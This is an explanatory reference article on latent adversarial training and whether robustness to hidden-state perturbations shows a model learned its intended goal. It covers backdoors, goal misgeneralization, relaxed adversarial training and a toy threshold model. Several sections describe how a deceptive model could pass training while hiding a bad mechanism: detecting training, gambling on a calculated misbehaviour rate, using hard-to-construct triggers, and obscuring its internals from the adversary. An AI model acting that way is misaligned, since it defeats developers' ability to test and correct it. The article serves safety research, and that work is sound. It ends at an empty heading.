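# Whether robustness to hidden-state perturbations shows that a model learned the intended goal

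## What are hidden-state perturbations, and what would it mean to have learned the intended goal?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method for training neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, to behave well in situations their developers did not foresee. While the network computes its answer, an optimisation procedure called the adversary alters the network's internal numbers to provoke bad behaviour. Training then adjusts the network until it behaves well despite the alteration. Researchers have used LAT against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce text its developers trained it to refuse, and against hidden behaviours that someone planted in a model.

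When the training succeeds, the adversary can no longer provoke the bad behaviour. Developers hope this means the model now has the goal they intended, but the same result could occur if the old tendency survives and needs a larger perturbation to trigger it, or if it depends on parts of the model that the adversary's changes do not affect. To tell these explanations apart, we need to be precise about what the adversary does and what it means for a model to have a goal.

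### Perturbing a hidden state

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights and passes on a new list. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. The numbers computed in between are the network's hidden states, or activations; "latent" is another word for hidden. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, text arrives as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to.

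We can split the network into two parts at some layer. The first part, f, turns the input x into the hidden state f(x), and the second part, g, turns that hidden state into the output g(f(x)). For a prompt of s tokens, in a model whose residual stream holds d numbers per position, f(x) is a grid of s × d numbers. The choice of layer doesn't change the network, but it determines which hidden state the adversary can alter.

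A perturbation δ is a grid of the same shape, added to the hidden state, so that g receives f(x) + δ instead of f(x). Its size is usually measured as its ordinary geometric length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The adversary must keep this length at or below a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. A limit is necessary because, as the forum post *Latent Adversarial Training* points out, an adversary that could apply large perturbations to the final layer could make a language model print any word, and no amount of training would prevent this.

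Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, set the method beside the older practice of input adversarial training. Let θ stand for all the network's weights, yᵢ for the desired output on training example xᵢ, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the actual output departs from the desired one. Input adversarial training solves

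min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ ) ]

and LAT solves

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ].

Both formulas read from the inside out. For each example, the adversary looks for the permitted δ that makes the loss largest. Training then changes the weights to make that loss small. The two steps alternate many times.

Input adversarial training and LAT differ only in where they apply δ. Input adversarial training adds δ to the input, such as the pixels of an image, so the adversary can reach only hidden states that some input produces. LAT leaves the input unchanged and adds δ to the hidden state, so g may receive a state that no real input would produce (an off-manifold state). Casper and colleagues think LAT is promising because this freedom lets training cover failures for which developers have no example input. The input formula has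 to be adapted for text, because you can't add a small vector to a word. Researchers either search for strings of words that cause failures or perturb the embeddings, the vectors into which a model first converts its tokens.

The adversary in that work raises the loss in any way that makes the desired output less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an adversary that searches for the perturbation that most increases the probability of a specific bad output, such as compliance with a harmful request.

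*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes an adversary that both makes a harmless reply less likely and makes a harmful one more likely. It perturbs the residual stream at four places, the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with a length limit of 6.0. To find δ, it takes 16 small steps in whichever direction most improves its objective, pulling δ back whenever it exceeds the limit. Such a short search may not reach the "max" in the formula, so training defends against the worst perturbation the search found, which may not be the worst one possible.

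Nobody involved expects a real attacker to edit a network's hidden states. Casper and colleagues are explicit that their ultimate aim is models that remain robust when conditions after release differ from those in training, rather than models that resist such edits. Robustness to hidden-state perturbations is a proxy for that broader robustness, and how good a proxy it is depends on what the model learned.

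### Why good behaviour in training leaves the goal open

Training shapes a model through rewards that developers choose, but it never directly sets the model's goal. Inner alignment is the problem of making the goal a trained model pursues match the goal its training rewarded. Outer alignment is the separate problem of rewarding the right thing.

The standard example is a simulated mouse in a maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the mouse by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts by trial and error and training strengthens whatever earned reward. The mouse earned reward by reaching a piece of cheese. The mazes varied, but during training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse navigated competently to the upper right corner and ignored the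 cheese.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which a model behaves as intended in training but competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Unlike an agent that has lost its capabilities and blunders into walls, this one kept its skill at mazes but used it to pursue the wrong goal. Here, "reach the corner" is a proxy goal, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines as a goal that calls for similar behaviour to the true goal in most training situations and radically different behaviour in some new ones.

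An agent that sought cheese and an agent that sought corners would have earned the same reward in every training maze, so nobody could have told them apart from the training record. LAT does not automatically help, because it adds altered hidden states to training but still takes the desired output yᵢ from the original example. If the cheese was in the corner in every training maze, the desired move also leads to the corner in every perturbed run.

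### Backdoors as stand-ins for hidden behaviour

Unlike the mouse, a deceptive model would behave well in training in order to pursue another goal later, which is more worrying. Researchers have no agreed naturally occurring example to test remedies on, so they often build a substitute. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) essay *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* defines a backdoor as a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger but leaves its behavior on other inputs mostly unchanged. The trigger might be a phrase, or a patch of pixels in an image. In the analogy, it corresponds to whatever clue a deceptive model would use to recognize that training is over.

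Backdoors make good test cases because the experimenter knows the bad behaviour is there and can check for it afterwards by supplying the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues note that backdoors are also hard to train away without knowing the trigger, because the trigger can be any feature of the input.

The analogy's main limit, which ARC points out, is that an adversary plants a backdoor, while a deceptive model would emerge from ordinary training. The deceptive model's trigger would also depend on its own reasoning about its circumstances rather than on a fixed phrase. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a related doubt in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They consider a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and argue that it is probably executing a conditioned response without trying to make Alice believe anything. An experiment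 that removes a backdoor may therefore have removed only a conditioned response, which leaves open whether the same method would work on a goal that guides planning across many situations.

### Two senses of having a goal

"The model learned the intended goal" can mean two things. In the behavioural sense, it means that the model acts on that goal in every relevant situation, including those that training left out. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use this sense in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there, and they say that this requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to pursue it.

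In the mechanistic sense, a model has learned the intended goal if it contains a representation of that goal and the representation drives its choices. The maze agent provides an example of the relevant evidence. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network from the same experiments and found eleven channels (grids of activations laid out like a map) that track the position of the cheese. Raising a single activation in one of these channels often sent the agent to the corresponding spot in the maze.

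Yet outside training, this same network sometimes goes to the corner instead of the cheese, even though it represents the intended target and that representation influences its moves. The opposite mismatch is at least conceivable. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a huge table of stored replies. If every reply were right, the model would satisfy the behavioural sense without representing any goal.

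The maze also shows how the two senses could diverge under LAT. Suppose an adversary raised the cheese-tracking activation for a distant spot in a training maze, and the agent headed there. LAT would treat this as an error, because the real cheese was still in the corner, and would train the agent to walk to the corner whatever those channels indicated. The agent would become more robust to perturbation and more inclined to pursue the proxy goal. This is a thought experiment, and a small perturbation budget might rule out so large an edit, but it shows that being robust and having learned the intended goal are different properties.

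Researchers have also begun to look for goals inside language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid towards a goal square, and decoded from its activations the approximate location of the goal and several of the model's upcoming moves. They argue that behaviour alone cannot establish what goal an agent has, because an agent with the wrong goal could behave well whenever that served its purpose. Decoding shows only that information about a goal is present in the network. Showing that the network acts on that information still requires an intervention like the one on the maze agent.

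Some researchers doubt that language models have goals in the mechanistic sense. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes significant debate over whether we can attribute beliefs, desires and goals to them at all. Smith and colleagues observe that we can safely assume that animals have drives such as feeding and fleeing, but that what drives a language model has, if any, is still open and contested.

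An experiment by Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gives the doubters some support. They asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings were coherent, predicting choices not used in the fitting with about 94% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts after being told that a winning text would bring about an outcome they had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see which outcome was at stake preferred the high-outcome text 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were instead directly urged to do well, judges preferred the resulting text 76.8% of the time. So a preference that a model reports consistently may not motivate its work. Consequences can still matter to these models, though, since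 they wrote worse texts when success would fund something harmful.

The behavioural sense also has difficulties. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese is seeking that piece, any piece, or an end to hunger. Any finite set of observations fits several goals that diverge under some untested condition. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that neither behaviour nor internals can yield an objective measure of goal-directedness. This counts against any claim to have identified a model's one true goal. It is a much weaker objection to a narrower test, such as moving the cheese, that checks whether a model still does the wrong thing when the intended goal and a specified proxy diverge.

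The question about LAT therefore still matters even if language models have no goals in the mechanistic sense. A sceptic can replace "pursues a bad goal" with "contains some mechanism that produces bad behaviour under certain conditions". A backdoor is such a mechanism, whether or not we call it a goal, and developers need to know what training did to it.

### Removal, raised threshold and concealment

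If a model had such a mechanism before LAT and now behaves well under every perturbation the adversary finds within its budget, one hypothesis is that training deleted or replaced the mechanism. Developers hope for this outcome, and Sheshadri and colleagues hope LAT will achieve it better than ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of good behaviour), which in their reading of earlier work largely suppresses unwanted capabilities without removing them. Removing the mechanism would still not establish that the model has the intended goal. For example, a mouse that no longer seeks corners might seek cheese, yellow things, or nothing in particular.

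Under the raised-threshold hypothesis, the mechanism is intact but needs a stronger signal to activate it. A reader's comment on *Latent Adversarial Training* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a certain very large number, which make one of its activations huge. An adversary limited to small changes cannot push that activation far enough to trigger the misbehaviour, but the right input can. How much this matters depends on which signals the model will encounter. If no real situation ever produced a strong enough signal, the model would have learned the intended goal in the behavioural sense, even though it still contained the old mechanism.

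Finally, concealment is the hypothesis that the mechanism survives in a form the perturbations do not reach, or that the model detects perturbation and behaves well under it. In the first case, a larger budget need not help, because the adversary is perturbing the wrong place or in the wrong direction. Another commenter on the same post worried that LAT might itself cause this. Training penalises the mechanisms the adversary can find, so it may steer a model away from only the deception that is easy to find. In the second case, the model's good behaviour depends on some mark that the perturbation leaves in the hidden state, which would be absent in ordinary use.

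## Why might perturbing hidden states reach a goal that inputs cannot?

Developers usually test a model by giving it inputs and watching what it does. A model with a bad goal can pass every such test if the inputs that would expose the goal are rare, or if nobody can produce them in advance. But if the goal depends on a mechanism inside the network, an adversary with access to the hidden states might activate that mechanism without the input that would normally trigger it. This is the main argument for LAT, and it grew out of earlier work on how little passing tests proves about a model's goal.

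### How little a clean record shows

In his 2019 forum post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger quantified the problem. He assumed that a model behaves acceptably on each step with a fixed probability p, independently of the other steps. "Acceptably" means roughly "without doing anything terrible", so an honest mistake is acceptable. Since p is unknown, he started with a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

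The model then completes n training steps without a failure. This makes values of p near 1 more plausible, and the probability density for p becomes (n + 1)pⁿ. To find the chance that the next m steps also go well, we average pᵐ over that density:

∫₀¹ pᵐ (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains, which is

m/(n + m + 1).

When n and m are both 1,000,000, this comes to 1,000,000/2,000,001, or almost exactly one half. Lowering the risk over the next million steps to 1% would require about 99 million steps without a failure.

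The uniform prior is pessimistic, as Hubinger acknowledges, because it treats a model that fails half the time as being as likely as one that almost never fails. The risk is also lower if a single failure does no lasting harm. By the same calculation, the chance of two or more failures is roughly the square of the chance of one, so a 1% risk becomes about one in 10,000. Continuing to train the model after release does not help in itself, since some of its actions may be impossible to undo.

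A more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes the model meets the same kinds of situation after release as in training. A deceptive model would be looking for differences between the two. Even if it found none, it could gamble. Suppose it gets what it wants by misbehaving at least once after release, but developers discard it if it misbehaves in training. Its best policy is to behave well on each step with the probability p that maximises

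pⁿ(1 − pᵐ),

which is its chance of surviving training multiplied by its chance of misbehaving at least once afterwards. The maximum falls where pᵐ = n/(n + m), so a model that survives training misbehaves after release with probability m/(n + m). With a million steps in each period this is again one half, although the model misbehaves on only about one step in 1.4 million.

ARC follows a similar rule in its research on understanding networks from their weights, which is never to assume that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. Input adversarial training improves on random sampling by searching for failures, but it can miss them too. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may try inputs the testers never considered, or search for failures with more resources than the developers had. A capable model may also behave well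 whenever it detects signs that it may be in training.

Training on the failures that testers find could make the remaining ones harder to detect. The forum post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* describes how penalties for discovered deception could teach a model to avoid detection by misbehaving only in situations that the tests do not cover.

### Describing a situation instead of constructing it

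Christiano's best-known example of a failure that input search cannot find is a model that behaves badly when its input contains the solution to a puzzle such as factoring RSA-2048, and behaves well otherwise. A reader's comment under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes the example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, and is the product of two primes that nobody has found. The model can check a proposed solution with a single multiplication, but an adversary would have to find the factors to trigger the bad behaviour. Understanding exactly how the model works would not help the adversary find them. If somebody published the factors after the model's release, the model could encounter them and misbehave.

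The example is artificial, but a deceptive model could use any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. Hubinger mentions the date, since a model trained on text from the web could treat a late enough date as a sign that training is over. Another commenter suggests a condition that might be impossible to satisfy, such as an input for which SHA-512, a standard scrambling function, returns all zeros. Cryptographers strongly suspect but have not proved that such an input exists, so an adversary could not show that the model would ever misbehave.

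Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a bad situation without constructing it, which makes the adversary's job easier. Such a description is called a pseudo-input, and training a model against pseudo-inputs is called relaxed adversarial training. For example, "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a valid pseudo-input, although nobody can write out such an input.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* sets out two conditions for the proposal to succeed. It must remain easy enough for the model to avoid behaving unacceptably on every pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model does behave unacceptably, if one exists. Allowing broader descriptions of inputs helps the adversary but can make the model's task impossible. Christiano's rules therefore exclude descriptions such as "inputs that would make the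 model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave well on inputs defined as making it murderous.

Hubinger's version replaces this strict rule with a weighting. Let α be a description of some class of inputs. The training penalty is then approximately

max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α),

where P(α) is the probability that an input fitting the description turns up after release. Suppose an overseer puts the chance of the model encountering the factors of RSA-2048 at 1%, and the chance that it would then misbehave at 90%. The penalty is at least 0.009, and training can act on it without anyone having factored the number. Far-fetched descriptions matter less because their P(α) is small.

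These probabilities are hard to estimate. In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer estimates them. The overseer is a stronger system built from the model itself, such as a human who can consult the model. It has to predict what the model would do on inputs the overseer cannot produce, which requires understanding the model's internals. Hubinger concludes that the scheme has little chance of working without much better tools for understanding those internals, and that the hardest requirement is the existence of a good and competitive model that the overseer can verify is good.

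ARC has since worked on estimating such probabilities directly. In its simplest illustration, an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active. If each feature is active on one input in 100, and they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible amount of sampling would reveal a risk that small, but anyone who knew the structure could calculate it. ARC also argues that even rough estimates could expose a deceptive model, because it would occasionally misjudge whether it was in training and so behave catastrophically far more often than a benign one, even if still very rarely. However, when ARC described these methods, they had not outperformed importance sampling, an existing technique that oversamples the inputs most likely to trigger the rare behavior.

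### Flipping the switch directly

Adam Jermyn's 2022 proposal, *Latent Adversarial Training*, does not require an overseer to estimate anything. Jermyn calls the model being trained the Agent and the adversary that alters its activations the Surgeon.

The Surgeon does not need the factors to make the RSA-2048 model misbehave. The middle of the network must contain a switch between good and bad behaviour. If the Surgeon flips it, the Agent misbehaves on an ordinary training input, where the loss can correct it.

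Jermyn compares the Surgeon to a source of intrusive thoughts. It can force the Agent to think about hurting people when the input is harmless, and training can then give the Agent safeguards against acting on the thought. The network can still represent the harmful act, but something later in the computation prevents it from acting on that representation, so this differs slightly from the removal hypothesis. A good model may well need to represent harmful acts without carrying them out. A reader commenting on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, which discusses the same idea, noted that an aligned model might contain a circuit for predicting what a hostile opponent will do, and that an adversary could mistake this useful ability for a hidden bad goal.

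A perturbed hidden state works much like a pseudo-input. It represents whatever situation would put the network in that state, without anyone having to construct that situation. But LAT has no equivalent of P(α). The perturbation budget allows small changes and forbids large ones, whether or not any real situation would produce them.

The Surgeon needs limits because otherwise it would always win. Jermyn would keep it away from the last few layers, where it could set the output directly. It should also change only a fraction of the activations in a layer, perhaps 10%, so that it can't replace the Agent's whole internal state. Each change should be bounded in size too, because an extreme enough change to even one activation can probably break the Agent without helping it learn anything useful.

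Jermyn expects researchers to find suitable limits on the Surgeon by experimenting on small models, and suggests loosening them as the Agent becomes more robust. An overly powerful Surgeon would be easy to notice, because the Agent would always do badly. An overly weak one would be much harder to notice, because the Agent would do well, just as it would if the training had worked.

Jermyn also wants the Surgeon to be simple, because a complicated one might acquire its own goal and train the Agent to serve that goal and deceive humans. The Surgeon would be more like a fuzzer (a program that tests software with semi-random data) than a second sophisticated model. It could follow the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each activation, or try random changes and favour the damaging ones. Jermyn suspects that a simple Surgeon could still find useful changes in a much more complex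 Agent, but calls this an intuition and says the approach would look much less appealing if it were wrong.

### Why a small change might be enough

Perturbing hidden states is easier than finding an input only if the adversary can find the right perturbation. Casper and colleagues give a reason to expect that it can. There are far more possible inputs than features that matter for a task, and as information passes through the layers, the network builds more compressed, abstract and structured representations. For instance, a threat can be worded in countless ways, but the network may represent what those wordings have in common similarly each time. An adversary that perturbs hidden states can then search among the concepts the network uses, and a modest change might activate a concept that would otherwise require a very particular input.

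Perturbing hidden states also has a practical advantage in language models, because hidden states vary continuously and an adversary can search them directly with gradients, which it cannot do with text. This partly answers a reader of *Latent Adversarial Training* who doubted that selectively modifying a model's inner state would be easier than searching for bad inputs.

Casper and colleagues cite several earlier experiments that give some support to the abstraction argument. In these experiments, researchers changed a language model's high-level behaviour by altering its hidden states, sometimes with steering vectors, which are fixed directions that push behaviour towards a concept. But the researchers generally knew which concept they were looking for, whereas a LAT adversary has to find the relevant one by following the loss. If a bad behaviour depends on a switch that is completely off,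 small changes to the switch may not affect the loss, which would leave the adversary with no gradient to follow.

Two details of how Casper and colleagues applied LAT also complicate the argument. They tried perturbing several layers, and in transformers they settled on a relatively early one, such as layer 3 of 24 in their text classifier. If abstraction were all that mattered, we might expect a later layer to work best. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch of unperturbed examples, to avoid pushing the network into irrelevant states. As a result, the adversary could not turn on a switch whose "on" value lay far outside the normal range, however large its budget.

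### Objections and replies

Readers who commented on *Latent Adversarial Training* raised most of the doubts that still apply to the method. As described earlier, one commenter worried that small changes could not move a very large activation, such as one that detects the factors of RSA-2048. The Surgeon could make small changes to the many activations that feed into the large one, but the commenter suspected that finding the right combination might be as hard as finding the factors.

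The same commenter suggested replacing the cap on each activation with a total budget. With a total of 6, the Surgeon could change one activation by 6 or 600 activations by 0.01 each. The usual LAT budget also lets the adversary concentrate its change in one place, so it addresses this part of the objection. A total of 6 would still be too small if the switch needs a change of 60.

Jermyn agreed and proposed deriving the cap from the Agent's own weights. If inputs and weights are around 1 in size, a network with k layers of N neurons cannot produce activations much larger than Nᵏ, so the Surgeon should not be able to exceed that either. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, this cap is 10³⁰, which is far too loose to be useful, and Jermyn noted that using the largest eigenvalue of each layer's weights would give a tighter one. Jermyn also favoured making the Surgeon account for the size of its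 edits as well as the Agent's loss. These ideas could let the Surgeon reach a large switch, but a limit loose enough to allow that might also let it wreck the Agent's computation, which the limits were supposed to prevent.

Another objection is that the switch may not be recognisable. A commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* pointed out that there is no limit to how thoroughly a network could scramble the rule that makes it misbehave on seeing the factors. Checking whether two circuits compute the same function takes a lot of computation in general, and making the model act as though it had seen the factors might require arbitrarily large changes. Jermyn's post also raises the possibility that a model's calculations might be effectively encrypted, but Jermyn thinks this unlikely in models that are not trying to deceive anyone, because researchers have found rich conceptual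 structure inside several kinds of model.

But LAT might create this problem itself. A commenter asked why the training would not push even a non-deceptive Agent towards encrypted internals, since these would also resist the Surgeon. Another reader replied that the Agent could cause this only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them, which would be very difficult. That reply is convincing about deliberate encryption, but LAT makes the loss depend on how the network responds to changes in its hidden states, so gradient descent will favour any weights that reduce the Surgeon's success, whether or not the Agent knows this is happening.

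Jermyn accepted that LAT pushes towards internals that are harder to attack, but hoped that training would reach genuine robustness, in which the Agent detects a rogue thought and does not act on it, more easily than encryption. The commenter suggested that the internals might only need to be slightly too obscure for the Surgeon to interpret, and Jermyn agreed that this could happen. Jermyn thought a Surgeon could always be made more powerful, and that the harder task was to build one powerful enough that a well-behaved Agent could still withstand. The commenter was not sure that a Surgeon of limited size could be made arbitrarily powerful, and the discussion did not resolve this.

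Another objection is that deception may develop too suddenly for LAT to catch. LAT works best if bad behaviour varies continuously with the hidden state, because a small push then makes the output slightly worse, which the Surgeon can use to choose its next push. It also helps if deception appears gradually during training, so that a model is slightly deceptive and easy to expose before it becomes very deceptive and hides its internals. One reader wondered whether more capable models might skip the early stage. Jermyn agreed that LAT assumes they will not, and thought a model assembled from pre-trained pieces could become deceptive more suddenly than one trained from scratch. The reader suggested training the Surgeon in step with the Agent or giving it more computing time. Jermyn liked the idea, which would help the Surgeon keep up with gradual changes but would help less with a sudden one.

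Jermyn also concedes that LAT cannot make a model safe once the model has developed robust deception, because by then it may have made its internals too inscrutable for the Surgeon to find anything. Jermyn hopes to prevent this by using LAT from the beginning. Jermyn's "weak suspicion" is that early deception would consist of a small circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour, and that the Surgeon could find this switch before the model hid it. In backdoor experiments, by contrast, researchers usually plant the bad behaviour first and apply LAT afterwards. Success there shows that LAT can affect an existing mechanism, but a simple backdoor is not a mechanism that the model has learned to hide from the adversary.

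Hubinger describes a model that is not deceptive now but would become so if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. Such a model may have no existing deceptive behavior for a perturbation to trigger. Perturbing its hidden states could expose the problem only if the change happened to have the same effect as the extra thinking or information.

### Acceptable behaviour is a weaker target than the intended goal

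Christiano and Hubinger designed relaxed adversarial training to make a model behave acceptably, not to give it the intended goal. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* defines acceptable behaviour by two conditions. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, its developers can be happy. Second, requiring the model always to behave acceptably should not make a hard problem much harder. Hubinger suggests that acceptability might include not deceiving people and corrigibility, which means accepting correction from humans.

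This standard is deliberately easy to meet. A model that does nothing interesting behaves acceptably, so high average reward has to come from ordinary training. A model can meet both requirements and still have a proxy goal. The mouse that runs to the upper right corner harms nobody, so it would count as acceptable in every maze, and it earned full reward in training because the cheese was always there. Even relaxed adversarial training that worked perfectly would not need to change this mouse.

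LAT, as Casper and colleagues define it, penalises any departure from the desired output on a training example, even a harmless one. This is stricter than penalising only unacceptable outputs, but it would not steer the mouse away from the corner either, because the desired moves in training all led there.

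## What does robustness within a fixed distance prove?

Suppose LAT succeeds completely, so that no perturbation of length ε or less makes the model misbehave on any training example. The model then behaves well throughout a ball of radius ε around each hidden state it produced in training. This doesn't directly prove anything about hidden states outside those balls. A small calculation shows that a model can meet this standard whether it has lost its bad mechanism or kept it almost intact.

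### A toy model with two routes to zero loss

The following model is this reference's own illustration and does not describe any real network. It has a single detector whose reading, s, is 0 on ordinary inputs and 10 on inputs that contain a trigger. The amount of bad output is

a · max(0, s − τ),

where τ is the threshold that the reading must pass before anything happens, and a is the strength of the response above the threshold. With a = 1 and τ = 1, ordinary inputs produce no bad output and the trigger produces 1 × (10 − 1) = 9.

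The developers don't know the trigger, so they train on ordinary inputs while an adversary raises s by up to ε. The adversary does the most damage by raising s from 0 to ε. Let u = ε − τ be the amount by which this exceeds the threshold. As long as u is positive, the bad output is a·u. The desired amount is zero, so we can take the loss to be ½(a·u)².

Training adjusts a and τ by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent that takes infinitely small steps. Each parameter moves in the direction that lowers the loss, at a rate equal to the slope of the loss:

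da/dt = −a·u² and dτ/dt = a²·u.

So training weakens the response and raises the threshold at the same time. Since u falls exactly as fast as τ rises, a² and u² both fall at the rate 2a²u², so a² − u² stays constant.

The loss is zero only when a or u is zero, and the conserved difference determines which one reaches zero. If a² starts out smaller than u², a shrinks to zero while u stays positive, and if a² starts out larger, u shrinks to zero instead. The table follows one model of each kind.

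| | Model trained with ε = 6 | Model trained with ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength a at the start | 1 | 5 |
| Threshold τ at the start | 1 | 1 |
| a² − u² throughout | −24 | 24 |
| Loss at the start | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Strength a at the end | 0 | about 4.90 |
| Threshold τ at the end | about 1.10 | 2 |
| Loss at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Output on the trigger, before and after | 9, then 0 | 45, then about 39.2 |

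Training with a budget of 6 removes the response, so the trigger no longer has any effect, as the removal hypothesis predicts. Training with a budget of 2 only raises the threshold to 2, the limit of what the adversary can reach. The trigger pushes the detector to 10, far past the new threshold, and still produces 87% of its original bad output.

A developer could not tell the two models apart by their training loss. Swapping a and u leaves the equations unchanged, and the two models start with those values swapped (1 and 5, 5 and 1), so their losses follow the same curve from 12.5 towards zero.

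A budget of 6 does not guarantee removal either. If a model starts with a = 5 and τ = 5, a budget of 6 exceeds the threshold by only 1. Training raises the threshold to 6 and reduces the trigger's output from 25 to about 19.6. If the threshold starts above the budget, the adversary never produces bad output, so training leaves the mechanism unchanged.

### How far the toy carries over to real networks

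The conserved difference is a simple case of a known property of neural networks. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives this property for networks whose units output max(0, input) and have no thresholds of their own. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, so under gradient flow the difference between the two layers' sums of squared weights stays constant. In the toy, doubling a and halving u likewise leaves a·u unchanged.

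Real training takes finite steps. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proves that, under suitable assumptions, such quantities are still approximately conserved, with an error that scales with the square of the step size. It also studies a simplified version of Adam, a widely used optimiser, in which every parameter moves at the same speed whatever the size of its slope. For a product of two single numbers, this conserves the difference between their absolute values instead of the difference between their squares. In the toy, the model trained with a budget of 2 would then end with a = 4, and the trigger would still produce 32. For larger layers, Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantity under simplified Adam, so both kinds of zero-loss solution would still exist, but we could not predict as precisely which route training takes.

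Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks every weight, matters more. It keeps reducing *a* even after the adversary has stopped succeeding, so the toy's bad response eventually fades. With a decay rate of 0.01, *a* takes about 460 units of time to lose 99% of its value, whereas the adversarial loss in the budget-2 model falls by 99% in about 0.1 units. Developers who stop training when the loss looks flat would therefore stop long before the bad response has faded. In a real network, the weights behind a bad response may also support useful behaviour, and ordinary training would then counteract the decay.

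The toy also assumes a sharp threshold, and some evidence suggests that real language models respond to changes in their hidden states in a similar way. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer. They then replaced one prompt's vector with blends of the two, moving from one to the other in 50 even steps, and measured how far the model's final hidden state moved. With dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very", the final hidden state barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. With similar prompts, it moved more steadily.

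The jumps were absent in untrained models and became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 7 billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. A model on such a plateau would look robust to small perturbations regardless of how it behaved beyond the edge. However, the blends in these experiments followed straight lines between the states of two ordinary prompts, and an adversary that chooses its own direction might find a much nearer edge.

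### A trigger spread over many detectors

Networks often represent one thing with many activations. Suppose the toy model has 16 detectors instead of one, and the bad response depends on their sum. Each detector outputs 0 on ordinary inputs and 10 on the trigger, so the trigger produces a sum of 160.

An adversary with a total length of 6 can make changes δ₁ to δ₁₆ as long as

δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₆² ≤ 36.

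The perturbation raises the sum most when it changes all 16 detectors equally. Raising each detector by 1.5 uses the whole budget, since 16 × 1.5² = 36, and raises the sum to 16 × 1.5 = 24. That is 15% of the 160 that the trigger produces. With one detector, the same budget reached 60% (6 out of 10).

The trigger can therefore cross any threshold between 24 and 160, but the adversary can't. If the threshold is 30, LAT with this budget has no effect on the mechanism. Reproducing the trigger's state would require a budget of √(16 × 10²) = 40. In general, with k detectors that each read r on the trigger, an adversary with budget ε can reach a fraction ε/(r√k) of the trigger's sum. For a fixed budget, this fraction shrinks as k grows.

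The number of detectors matters here only because each one still reads 10. If the trigger instead raised each of the 16 detectors by 2.5, the hidden state would be 10 away from an ordinary one, the same distance as with a single detector. The detectors would sum to 40, and the adversary could still reach 24, or 60% of that. A distributed representation is out of the adversary's reach when its activations together form a vector longer than the budget, even if no single activation is unusually large.

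The effect of a budget also depends on what it applies to. If the 16 detectors sat at 16 different token positions and the adversary could make a change of length 6 at each position, it could raise the sum to 96. So adversaries could have very different power in two experiments that both use ε = 6. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way. They tried a distance measure that adjusted for differences in neurons' ranges, but it made no clear difference to their results.

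According to *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Christiano's second condition was that the adversary should easily find a failure if one exists. An adversary limited to a ball of fixed radius fails this condition whenever every hidden state that sets off the mechanism, including the trigger's, lies outside the ball.

### When the guarantee covers a dangerous input

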